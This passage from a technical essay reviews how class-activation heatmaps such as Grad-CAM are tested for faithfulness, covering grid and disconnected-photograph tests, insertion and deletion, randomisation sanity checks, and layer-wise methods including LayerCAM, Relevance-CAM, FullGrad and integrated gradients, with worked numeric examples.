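The score is 1 if all the positive attribution falls inside the right photograph and 0.25 if the map is uniform.

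GridPG is a fairer test than an object's outline when a network uses context. If one of the four photographs shows a train, a map that highlights the rails scores as well as one that highlights the locomotive, because both are in that photograph's quarter of the grid.

But GridPG still assumes that the evidence for a class comes only from that class's photograph. In one grid, two of the photographs showed dogs of different breeds. The network had classified each correctly on its own, but in the grid, the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed. A map that highlighted both dogs would score lower on GridPG even though it might be correct.

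### Disconnecting the photographs

To remove this ambiguity, Rao and colleagues changed the network so that only one photograph could affect the score, a test they call DiFull, for "fully disconnected". Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately, so no cell's receptive field reaches into a neighbouring photograph. Each also has its own head, which receives only that photograph's feature maps. Nothing outside the top-left photograph can affect the top-left head's score, so any attribution outside it is an error.

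They also put a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner. A method that highlights whatever is typical of the class will highlight both photographs, although only one can affect the score.

Grad-CAM highlighted both copies because it gives a channel that responds to the class one weight for all four photographs. If the channel is equally active on the two copies and inactive elsewhere, each copy gets half of the map, and the score is 0.5 instead of 1. The other methods that give each channel a single weight also did worse than on GridPG. LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, did not have this problem.

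Integrated gradients and gradient times input scored almost perfectly because a disconnected photograph has a gradient of zero and so gets no attribution. Rao and colleagues therefore describe a high DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method. The test doesn't check where attribution falls inside the connected photograph, so a map that coloured the whole top-left quarter evenly would get a perfect score.

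The result is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet, where both copies of the class contribute to the score and a map should highlight both. DiFull replaces the network's single average over the whole grid with a separate average for each photograph, which creates the dependence on position that Grad-CAM can't represent. A fully connected head can have this dependence without modification.

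Rao and colleagues accept that DiFull is artificial, but suggest that it matters in practice for networks that learn to rely on a fixed part of the image. They also tried a less artificial version, DiPart, in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid but each photograph still has its own head, so a little information can leak across the borders through the receptive fields. The results were much the same, so Grad-CAM can fail even when the photographs aren't completely disconnected, although the failure does require separate heads.

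### Comparing methods at the same layer

Most comparisons of heatmaps compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient methods at the pixels, so the methods differ both in their formulas and in how much of the network they explain. Rao and colleagues separated these two differences by running every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. They first used VGG11 and ResNet-18, and a longer version of the study extended the comparison to seven networks and every depth.

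When applied at the pixels, integrated gradients and gradient times input did badly on GridPG, with positive attributions nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last layer, both located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also failed when applied at the pixels. On VGG19, its median score there was below the 0.25 of a uniform map. This is unsurprising, because Grad-CAM gives one weight to each channel and the pixels have only red, green and blue, so its map is just a recoloured copy of the input image.

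Between these layers, integrated gradients and gradient times input improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM did poorly until close to the end of the network.

Part of this result is mathematically guaranteed for five of the seven networks, which have global average pooling and one linear layer. On these networks, gradient times input at the last layer, also called HiResCAM, matches Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients also matches Grad-CAM if its baseline sets every activation to zero, because the gradient is the same all along the path. The agreement is therefore informative mainly for the two VGGs, whose heads have several layers.

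Good localisation seems to need both a late layer and multiplication by the activations. On VGG19, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation remained noisy even at the last layer and concentrated only slightly on the right photograph.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the usual comparisons are unfair because Grad-CAM has the easier task. They see a trade-off between how much of the network's calculation an attribution explains and how easy it is to read. Attributions computed near the pixels explain more but are often too noisy to be useful, while the more readable ones from the last layer explain only a small part of the calculation.

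Their tests of layer-wise relevance propagation show another way to improve localisation without improving faithfulness. A setting, $\gamma$, controls how much extra weight the method gives to positive contributions as it works backwards. The method located the right photograph poorly when $\gamma$ was 0.01 or below, especially at the pixels, but did well at every layer when it used only positive contributions.

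Rao and colleagues think this is because the pixel-level map then inherits its pattern of positive and negative attributions from the last layer, where localisation is already good. The score improves because the method leaves out negative contributions at the intermediate layers, though these are part of what the network computed. The method can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and can even highlight pixels that have no influence on the output.

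### What this means for Grad-CAM's reputation

Much of Grad-CAM's early reputation came from comparisons across layers, such as the ImageNet localisation test, where it beat pixel gradients. The same-layer results suggest that much of this lead came from stopping at the last layer. Rao and colleagues didn't repeat the ImageNet test, so we don't know exactly how much.

This distinction matters for the claim that Grad-CAM explains a network better than pixel gradients do. Explaining thirteen more layers is harder, and a noisier map doesn't mean that those layers are explained less well. Anyone who only wants a box around a dog can ignore the distinction, since choosing a good layer is part of designing a good method.

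Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with where people look. Across 1,374 pairs of images and questions, Grad-CAM's maps for a question-answering network had a rank correlation of 0.136 with human attention maps. That is higher than chance, but the correlation measures how closely the maps match human attention, not how faithfully they reflect the network. If a network answered correctly in a way no person would, a faithful map should have a low correlation with human attention.

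### Agreement with occlusion

Faithfulness tests that don't use outlines compare the heatmap with the network's behaviour. For the occlusion test in the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues covered each location in a photograph and measured how much the class score changed. They ranked the locations by that change, calculated how well this ranking matched the heatmap's, and averaged the rank correlations over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007.

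| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" concludes from an occlusion test that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the existing methods. Occlusion runs the whole network from the pixels to the score, so the test is relevant to what readers usually take a heatmap to mean. The test also doesn't depend on the network having used the object. If covering the rails lowers the train score, a map does better on the test by highlighting the rails.

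The evidence supports the ranking of the methods better than the claim of faithfulness, because 0.254 is weak agreement. Occlusion maps are noisy and depend on patch size, so it is hard to say how high a good method should score. CAM exactly accounts for the head of the kind of network it requires, yet it scored only 0.208. The low scores may therefore partly reflect the coarse grid, the unexplained earlier layers or noise in the occlusion maps, rather than wrong channel weights.

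Occlusion also produces broad patches, which might favour a method with broad highlights over one that draws thin edges. That can't fully explain guided backpropagation's low score, because Guided Grad-CAM also draws thin edges and scored highest.

### Insertion and deletion

Another pair of tests removes or restores the photograph's pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them. In the deletion test, software removes pixels from the most highlighted to the least and records the probability of the predicted class as it removes them. If the prediction depends on the highlighted pixels, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is good.

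Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, ran both tests on a small convolutional network that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. The network correctly classified 99.52 per cent of test photographs, all taken against a uniform background. They wanted to know whether it relied on the diseased tissue or on the background. They tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs, using the removal or restoration of pixels in random order as a baseline.

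| Test | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | Random order | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 | Lower |

Both methods did slightly better than the random order on insertion and clearly worse than it on deletion. Mandal and colleagues give more weight to insertion. They argue that the leaf fills most of the frame and evidence of disease is spread across it, so removing one compact region leaves much of that evidence in place.

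The same heatmap can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a photograph of a train has four parts (wheels, windows, sky and gravel), and the network gives "train" a probability of 1 if the wheels or the windows are visible and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a heatmap ranks the wheels first, then the sky, the gravel and the windows.

Insertion restores the wheels first, and the probability goes straight to 1. Deletion removes the wheels first, but the windows keep the probability at 1 until the last step. The area under the curve is 0.875 in both cases. A random order averages 0.71 on each test, so the map beats it on insertion and loses to it on deletion. The map is right about the wheels but wrong about the windows. Insertion tests whether the highlighted part is enough for the prediction, and deletion tests whether the prediction needs it. Here the wheels are enough, but the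 prediction doesn't need them.

Mandal and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, but it weakens their conclusion. If the evidence is spread over the leaf, many regions would be enough for the prediction, so passing the insertion test doesn't distinguish the highlighted region from the others.

The random control is also a poor match for the heatmap. Deleting scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole leaf, which may be why random deletion lowered the probability so quickly. Random insertion may have done so well because it restores a thin sample of the whole leaf. A randomly placed patch of leaf, the same size and shape as the highlighted region, would be a better comparison.

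Removing pixels doesn't always remove their influence. Rao and colleagues note that the network may respond to the shape and position of the blank patch. For example, blacking out a locomotive along its outline leaves its silhouette. Mandal and colleagues used a blurred image as their baseline, which avoids hard edges but preserves broad areas of colour. DiFull avoids the problem by disconnecting the photographs from the head instead of painting over them.

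Mandal and colleagues also describe highlights on the leaf rather than the background as direct evidence that the network had not learned to use the background. Draelos and Carin object to this inference from localisation, and it is particularly weak for these photographs because a highlight will often land on a leaf that fills most of the frame, and a plain background probably gives the last layer little to respond to.

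They examined five photographs that the network misclassified and found that the maps for the correct disease and the predicted one both fell on the leaf. They concluded that the network focused on the right area but failed to tell the diseases apart. The maps are consistent with that, but they look much like the maps for correct predictions, so a user couldn't have spotted the errors from them.

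### Randomising the network

The best-known test of heatmaps checks whether they depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) after noticing that some popular heatmaps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses neither a network nor training data, so its output can't explain either one.

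The test has two versions. In one, the researchers replace the trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the class scores and working back layer by layer to the image. They make a new heatmap at each stage and compare it with the original. They also randomise one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact. In the other, they shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

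Plain pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed both versions of the test. When the labels were shuffled, Grad-CAM's highlights broke up into more disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even after all the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. That would explain why its maps look convincing whatever the network has learned.

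Guided Grad-CAM's failure affects some of the evidence for Grad-CAM, because Selvaraju and colleagues used the guided version in both of their studies with human workers. Guided Grad-CAM also had the highest correlation with occlusion, so a method can do best on one test of faithfulness and still fail another outright.

A person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps after many layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions had changed almost completely. The bird probably stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the background pixels are zero, so gradient times input gives them an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, and the digit stays visible.

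Gradient times input therefore does better than Grad-CAM on DiFull, which detects attribution to places that can't affect the score, and worse on the randomisation test, which detects maps that don't change when the network does.

### What passing the randomisation test shows

Passing the randomisation test shows that a map depends on the network's weights. Guided backpropagation failed the test, so passing is meaningful, but a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator would pass, because its map would change completely after every randomisation, but the map would explain nothing about the network.

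A Grad-CAM map can be wrong and still pass the randomisation test. In the earlier four-cell example, the head's weights were 2, 0, 0 and 0, and Grad-CAM put the strongest colour on a cell whose weight was 0. If randomisation changes the first weight to −2, the average weight becomes −0.5 and the final ReLU leaves the map blank. The map passes because it responds strongly to the change in weights, even though it was wrong to begin with.

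Adebayo and colleagues present the test as a way to reject methods, and they don't claim that passing it proves a method correct. If a map stays the same under a change that should matter for the task, the user can safely discard the method.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how one measures change. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures, including rank correlation and SSIM, which measures visual similarity. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were among the highest, about the same as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which failed. This may be because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, and two smooth maps can have similar structure even if they highlight different places. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the changes in Grad-CAM's maps as large, based on how the pictures look.

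Studies that use Grad-CAM sometimes repeat the randomisation test on their own network. When Mandal and colleagues randomised the head and last stage of their network, the maps became nearly uniform and no longer showed the leaf. They conclude that the localisation came from the learned weights and not from edges in the photograph. That follows from the result, but the result doesn't establish that the trained network's map correctly showed which part of the leaf mattered to the prediction.

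### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the results of these checks depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map may reasonably highlight it too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were working perfectly. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs that show a single object in the centre.

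They express this as a problem of confounding, in which a third factor affects both of the things being compared. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines what the test images look like. To separate these effects, they compare the maps over several possible tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the heatmap that a method gives for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The last factor is the probability of the task given the image. The original test includes only the natural task, such as naming the digit.

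Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network's map should differ from a random network's. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the photograph from a chosen group of classes.

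On these tasks, guided backpropagation's maps differed clearly between the random and the trained network. In the paper's examples, they highlighted the digit or the added shape, whichever the network had learned to name. For the espresso and the baboon, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. Plain pixel gradients did the same, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

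These experiments show that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the network, whereas the original results had seemed to suggest that it didn't depend on it at all. They don't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs. If its map of a bird looks the same before and after randomisation, a user who sees only that map still can't tell whether the network has learned anything. The evidence is also mainly example images, and Yona and Greenfeld didn't test Grad-CAM.

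Passing the randomisation test is also weaker evidence when a method was designed to pass it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that its maps respond more strongly to randomisation. When a network was fitted to randomised data, the shape of a handwritten 3 stayed visible with the original formula but disappeared with the modified one. This fixes the fault that the test detects, but it doesn't show that the maps are more accurate for a properly trained network.

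Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a network with a method that ignores it, but they worry that this requirement may be too weak to separate the many methods that meet it. They suggest comparing methods on artificial tasks that resemble the intended use and have a known answer, instead of ruling a method out for every purpose. For example, someone who wants to know which of two objects a network used could train it on pairs like the espresso and the baboon, then check whether Grad-CAM highlights the right one.

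## Explaining the earlier layers as well

Grad-CAM on VGG's last convolutional layer leaves thirteen of the network's sixteen layers of weights unexplained. Computing the map at an earlier layer moves some of those thirteen from the front end to the head, which is the part Grad-CAM explains. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps get worse at earlier layers, and later papers have measured the decline.

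*Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) measured how well Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the box around the object in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The network was a ResNet-50, which has four groups of layers. The overlap was 0.34 at the last group and fell to 0.22, 0.18 and 0.12 at successively earlier groups.

Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, used a test that doesn't depend on boxes. They kept the half of each photograph that the map rated highest, replaced the rest with a blurred copy, and measured how far the class probability fell. With Grad-CAM on a sixteen-layer VGG, it fell by an average of 45 per cent at the fourth pooling layer, 73 per cent at the third and 84 per cent at the second.

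### Why the average gradient fails

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all the cells in its feature map. This loses nothing just before global average pooling, where the gradients are the same in every cell, but at earlier layers they can differ from cell to cell. Neighbouring cells can even have gradients of opposite sign, because ReLUs leave different paths to the score active for each cell.

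Early channels also respond to edges all over a photograph. Suppose one responds to vertical edges, and the photograph shows a cat on the left and a fence at the top right. The activations and gradients might be

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average gradient is 0.25, so the Grad-CAM map is

$$0.25\,A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

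The fence is the brightest cell, although a stronger activation there would lower the cat score. If the fence's gradient were −3, the average gradient would be −0.25 and the final ReLU would leave the map blank.

Rao and colleagues found much the same with grids of four photographs. When they applied Grad-CAM and similar methods at the input pixels, the maps highlighted edges in all four, whatever class they were explaining.

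### A separate weight for each cell

LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed to work at any layer, replaces the average with each cell's own positive gradient:

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)A^k_{ij}\right).$$

In the example, this gives 4 and 2 on the cat and 0 on the fence. Jiang and colleagues compute such maps at several layers and combine them, so the late layers provide the rough position and the early layers add the detail.

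LayerCAM's formula is close to HiResCAM's, but it removes negative gradients before adding up the channels. Suppose a second channel contributes −5 in the top-left cell, where the edge channel contributes 4. HiResCAM would show the sum, −1, while LayerCAM would show 4. LayerCAM's map looks cleaner partly because it leaves out evidence against the class.

LayerCAM held up much better than Grad-CAM in Qiu and colleagues' test. The probability fell by 24 per cent at the fourth pooling layer and by 31 per cent at the second. LayerCAM still depends on gradients, which get noisier in layers closer to the image. Rao and colleagues found its maps weak and noisy at the input pixels.

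### Weights from relevance propagation

Relevance-CAM keeps one weight per channel but sets it without gradients. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, with this rule for passing relevance from one layer to the one before it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,w^+_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the later layer, $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the earlier one, and $w^+_{ij}$ is the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero. Each unit in the earlier layer gets a share of $R_j$ in proportion to its positive contribution to unit $j$.

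This rule tends to give similar results for different classes in the same photograph. To counter that, Lee and colleagues start with the score $y^c$ for the chosen class and $-y^c/(N-1)$ for each of the other $N-1$ classes, which cancels much of what the classes have in common. They carry the relevance back to the layer they want to explain, add it up in each channel, and use the total as the channel's weight.

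The table gives the overlap with the object's box that Lee and colleagues measured at each group of layers in ResNet-50.

| Group of layers | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1 (nearest the image) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

All three methods give each channel a single weight, so the differences come from how they choose it. This suggests that noisy gradients cause much of Grad-CAM's decline on this network. Lee and colleagues plotted the weights for a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. At group 3, Grad-CAM's weights were noisy and fairly uniform across channels, and even the channel with the largest weight didn't pick out the fish.

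Relevance-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM was much smaller on VGG than on ResNet-50. When Lee and colleagues kept only the highest-rated half of each photograph, the probability at VGG's third pooling layer fell by 72 per cent with Relevance-CAM and 85 per cent with Grad-CAM. At group 2 of ResNet-50, it fell by 39 and 75 per cent respectively.

### Whether early layers recognise objects

Lee and colleagues conclude that even the first group of layers in ResNet-50 extracts class-specific information. They point out that relevance sets only the channel weights, so the positions in the map come from the early layer. Their map highlighted a zebra and left out the elephant beside it, which no choice of weights could do if every channel in that layer responded to edges everywhere.

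The argument rules out channels that respond to all edges alike, but a channel that responds to stripes would also distinguish a zebra from an elephant. A cell at the end of the first group depends on a window of only 35 by 35 pixels, which can contain a few stripes but rarely a whole animal.

In another example from Lee and colleagues, a magpie sitting on a rod, the maps from the last two groups highlighted only the bird, but the map from the first group also highlighted the rod. They suggest that the early layers treat the two as one class because magpies in ImageNet often sit on branches. The simpler explanation fits here too, since the bird and the rod may just produce similar local patterns.

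### Tracing the last-layer map backwards

Qiu and colleagues blame the single weight per channel for the poor early maps, because one early channel can respond to both the object and its surroundings. Relevance-CAM's results on ResNet-50 suggest that the single weight isn't the only cause. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) also reports that a modified Grad-CAM can get useful detail from shallow layers while keeping one weight per channel.

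Qiu and colleagues' own method, FG-CAM (fine-grained CAM), avoids choosing weights for early channels at all. It has three steps:

1. Multiply each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its weight from Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, without adding up the channels.
2. Divide these values among the cells of the layer before, using the positive-only rule above, and repeat until reaching the chosen layer.
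3. Add up the channels there and set negative values to zero.

The table gives the average fall in probability, in per cent, when only the highest-rated half of the photograph stays sharp. Lower is better.

| Method | Fourth pooling | Third pooling | Second pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.53 | 72.89 | 83.80 |
| Score-CAM | 32.63 | 51.24 | 57.06 |
| LayerCAM | 24.25 | 27.32 | 30.76 |
| FG-CAM, starting from Grad-CAM | 18.69 | 19.55 | 19.65 |

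FG-CAM's result hardly changes as the grid grows from 14 by 14 to 56 by 56 cells. Fine resolution can't be the main reason for that result, since Grad-CAM's map at the second pooling layer is also 56 by 56 and did worst. The test may still favour fine maps, because many small sharp patches over a blurred copy can leave most of a photograph recognisable.

FG-CAM's main weakness is that it inherits any mistakes in the last-layer map. On the masked VGG, for example, Grad-CAM highlighted animals in the dead zone, which couldn't affect the score. Starting from that map, FG-CAM would trace the highlight back to the animals' pixels and show them in fine detail. It improves the step from cells to pixels but doesn't check whether the head used those cells.

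### Adding up all the layers

FullGrad collects contributions from every layer instead of choosing one. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start from ReLU networks without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. In such a network, doubling every pixel value doubles the score. Gradient times input, added up over the pixels, therefore equals the score exactly. In a network with biases, the biases account for the rest:

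$$S^c(x)=\sum_p x_p\,\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial x_p}+\sum_b b\,\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial b}.$$

The first sum runs over the pixel values and the second over all the biases in the network.

The second sum accounts for the score that HiResCAM missed in the earlier two-layer head. That head computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, and at $a=3$ the gradient was zero, so HiResCAM attributed none of the score of 1 to the cell. The −1 inside the second ReLU is a bias with a gradient of −1, so it contributes $(-1)\times(-1)=1$, which is the whole score.

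A convolutional filter adds the same bias at every position, but the gradient differs between positions, so multiplying the two gives a grid of contributions. FullGrad takes the absolute values in each grid, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. It then adds all the grids to a map of gradient times input at the pixels. In an example from a sixteen-layer VGG, the sum outlined the object well, although no single layer's grid did.

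Srinivas and Fleuret report that FullGrad beat competing methods on two tests. In one, they removed pixels and measured the effect on the network. In the other, they retrained the network after removing pixels. They acknowledge that retraining can teach a network to use parts of the photograph it had ignored, and the test then no longer explains the original network.

The equation is exact, but the heatmap distorts it. Taking absolute values makes evidence against the class look like evidence for it. After rescaling, a channel that contributed 0.01 to the score has the same range of colours as one that contributed 10. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* adds that the practical version leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers.

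*LibraGrad* (2024) describes an extension of FullGrad, called FullGrad+, that also adds gradient times activation from every layer. In a ReLU network without biases, the products at each layer add up to the full score, so summing them over ten layers would count the score ten times. The result may still be a useful picture, but it no longer divides the score among its causes.

In their review of 57 papers, Eshghi and colleagues describe a shift from explaining one class score at one coarse layer towards multi-layer and comparative maps. They warn that a finer map can amplify noise if the method doesn't separate the classes well.

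One recent method, SAMLCAM, weights positions as well as channels and merges maps from several layers. In *Spatial attention-based multilayer fusion method for high-quality class activation map*, Zhang, Zhang and Wang report that it located objects more than 8 per cent better than the weakest method they compared it with. It did slightly worse on tests of the network's confidence, which they attribute to the map leaving out background around the object. If the network was using that background, leaving it out made the map less faithful.

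### Going back to the pixels

Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation can trace a prediction back through all the earlier layers to the input pixels, so they don't need to enlarge a coarse grid to fit the photograph, though both methods have drawbacks.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, so its result depends on the network's behavior along that path. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 10 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$ at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 to $x_1$ and 3.5 to $x_2$ at (1.5, 1.5).

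The ranking changes even though the same formula, $3x_1+x_2$, applies at both points. This is reasonable for dividing up the total change from the baseline, but misleading for someone who wants to know which input matters more to a small change from the current point. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no heatmap of the inputs alone can, in general, both account for the full output and depend only on the local formula.

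Relevance propagation depends heavily on its settings, especially $\gamma$, the extra weight it gives to positive contributions. A common form of the rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w^+_{ij})}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j}+\gamma w^+_{i'j})}\,R_j.$$

Suppose three units contribute 4, 2 and −3 to a unit whose output and relevance are both 3. The table shows how the rule divides that relevance among them.

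| $\gamma$ | Unit contributing 4 | Unit contributing 2 | Unit contributing −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 1.67 | −2 |
| Very large | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 3, so users can't choose between the settings by checking whether the score is conserved. The differences between settings build up over the layers, which fits the strong effect that $\gamma$ had on localisation in Rao and colleagues' tests. Users also have to choose rules for the fully connected layers and the first layer, and decide how to treat batch normalisation, a step that centres and rescales each channel's values.

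The positive-only rule can even highlight pixels that have no influence on the output. Rao and colleagues constructed an example with DiFull's disconnected photographs by inserting a layer before the head. This layer passed on the connected photograph's activations unchanged. It also had two units that summed the disconnected photographs' activations with opposite signs, so their effects on the score cancelled.

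The positive-only rule ignores the negative unit and sends relevance to the positive one. If the connected photograph contributed 6 and the positive unit contributed 94, the disconnected photographs would get 94 per cent of the relevance, even though they have no effect on the score. This classifier is contrived, but trained networks also contain positive and negative contributions that partly cancel, and the rule ignores the negative ones there too.

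### Blurring the pixel-level map

Rao and colleagues made pixel-level integrated gradients maps easier to read by blurring them with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. For a kernel $K$ pixels wide, they used a standard deviation of $K/4$ pixels.

On VGG19 with a kernel 257 pixels wide, the blurred map put more of its positive attribution in the correct photograph of a four-photograph grid than last-layer Grad-CAM did, while explaining the whole network instead of only the head. Its DiFull score fell slightly because the blur spread some attribution across the borders between photographs.

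They then checked whether the two methods did well on the same grids by calculating the rank correlation between the methods' localisation scores across all grids.

| Kernel width (pixels) | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 17 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The correlation on VGG19 rose from 0.30 to 0.78 with the 129-pixel kernel. It was 0.72 with the wider kernel that beat Grad-CAM on localisation.

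One interpretation is that the last-layer map is often a fair summary of the whole network. In a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums, gradient times input, summed over the pixels, equals the score apart from the biases' contribution. If each last-layer cell depends mostly on nearby pixels, the pixel contributions in an area should add up to roughly the contribution of the cells at that location. Rao and colleagues give this as the likely reason that blurring helps.

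The size of the best kernel fits this explanation. The rough method used for VGG-16 gives a standard deviation of about 30 pixels for the influence of pixels on a last-layer cell in VGG19, and the 129-pixel kernel has a standard deviation of 32. The match may be partly luck, since the researchers tested only a few widths and the correlation is nearly as high for the neighbouring widths.

Alternatively, both methods may respond to the same coarse evidence, such as how clearly a photograph shows its class. If another photograph in the grid contains a similar animal, both maps may spread onto it, which lowers both scores. The correlation compares only these scores, so one map could highlight a train's wheels and the other its windows, and the scores could still correlate perfectly. Blurring also removes detail that might show such a difference. The two methods aren't independent, because integrated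 gradients also runs backwards through the head.

Rao and colleagues' example maps look alike within the photographs, which partly supports the first interpretation. The result is good evidence that last-layer Grad-CAM on VGG19 usually points to the same photograph as an explanation of the full network. It is weak evidence about which part of the object mattered, and it doesn't address which cue the network used there. On ResNet-152, where the correlation never exceeded 0.48, the case that last-layer Grad-CAM fairly summarizes the full network is weaker, even at the level of whole photographs.

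### The effect of batch normalisation

Blurring doesn't help every method on every network. With gradient times input, it clearly improved localisation on VGG19 but not on ResNet-18 or ResNet-152. The ResNets use batch normalisation and the standard VGG19 doesn't. To test whether this explained the difference, Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, and the improvement disappeared.

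They explain that centring a channel's values around zero makes the signs of the contributions close to random. The biases then carry the information about whether a feature counts for or against the class, and gradient times input leaves them out. This agrees with Srinivas and Fleuret's observation that the biases from batch normalisation are often much larger than a network's ordinary ones. Blurring can average out noise, but it can't restore the contributions that gradient times input omits.

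Integrated gradients still improved with blurring on the ResNets. Its attributions add up to the change in the score from the baseline, so they reflect the biases' effect on that change. It takes more computation because it needs the gradient at many points along the path. Blurring adds almost no computation. SmoothGrad, the main alternative for reducing noise, needed 15 noisy copies of each image in Rao and colleagues' comparison. It located photographs less well than blurring did, except when applied to gradient times input on ResNet-18.

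### Showing what as well as where

Even a pixel-level map doesn't separate features that occur in the same place. Concept relevance propagation separates them by handling one channel at a time. It keeps the chosen channel's relevance, sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero, and propagates the result back to the pixels.

In the earlier cat example, the stripes contributed 5 and the curve of the back 1, but the heatmap showed only their sum. Tracing each channel back to the pixels separately gives two maps, one totaling 5 for the stripes and one totaling 1 for the curve.

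The separate maps add up to the ordinary one because the rule divides each unit's relevance in fixed proportions for a given photograph. A person still has to work out what each channel responds to by looking at images in which it is particularly active or relevant, and may misjudge a channel that responds to several things. The results also depend on the settings of relevance propagation, so a different value of $\gamma$ could change both the totals and the maps.

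CRAFT instead looks for patterns that recur in a layer's activations and illustrates each with pieces of images. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) compares it with Grad-CAM on 90 trained networks of three kinds. One measure of faithfulness had no consistent relation to the network's accuracy for either method. On two other measures, based on removing highlighted pixels, CRAFT's scores rose with accuracy for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

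The comparison applied both methods at the last convolutional layer. CRAFT can therefore suggest that a pattern in that layer represents stripes and estimate how much the head relied on it, but it doesn't trace how the earlier layers produced the pattern from the photograph.

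## Grad-CAM in medical imaging

Medicine is probably the hardest practical test for Grad-CAM, because findings are often small, the last-layer grid is coarse, and developers offer the maps to doctors as a reason to trust a diagnosis.

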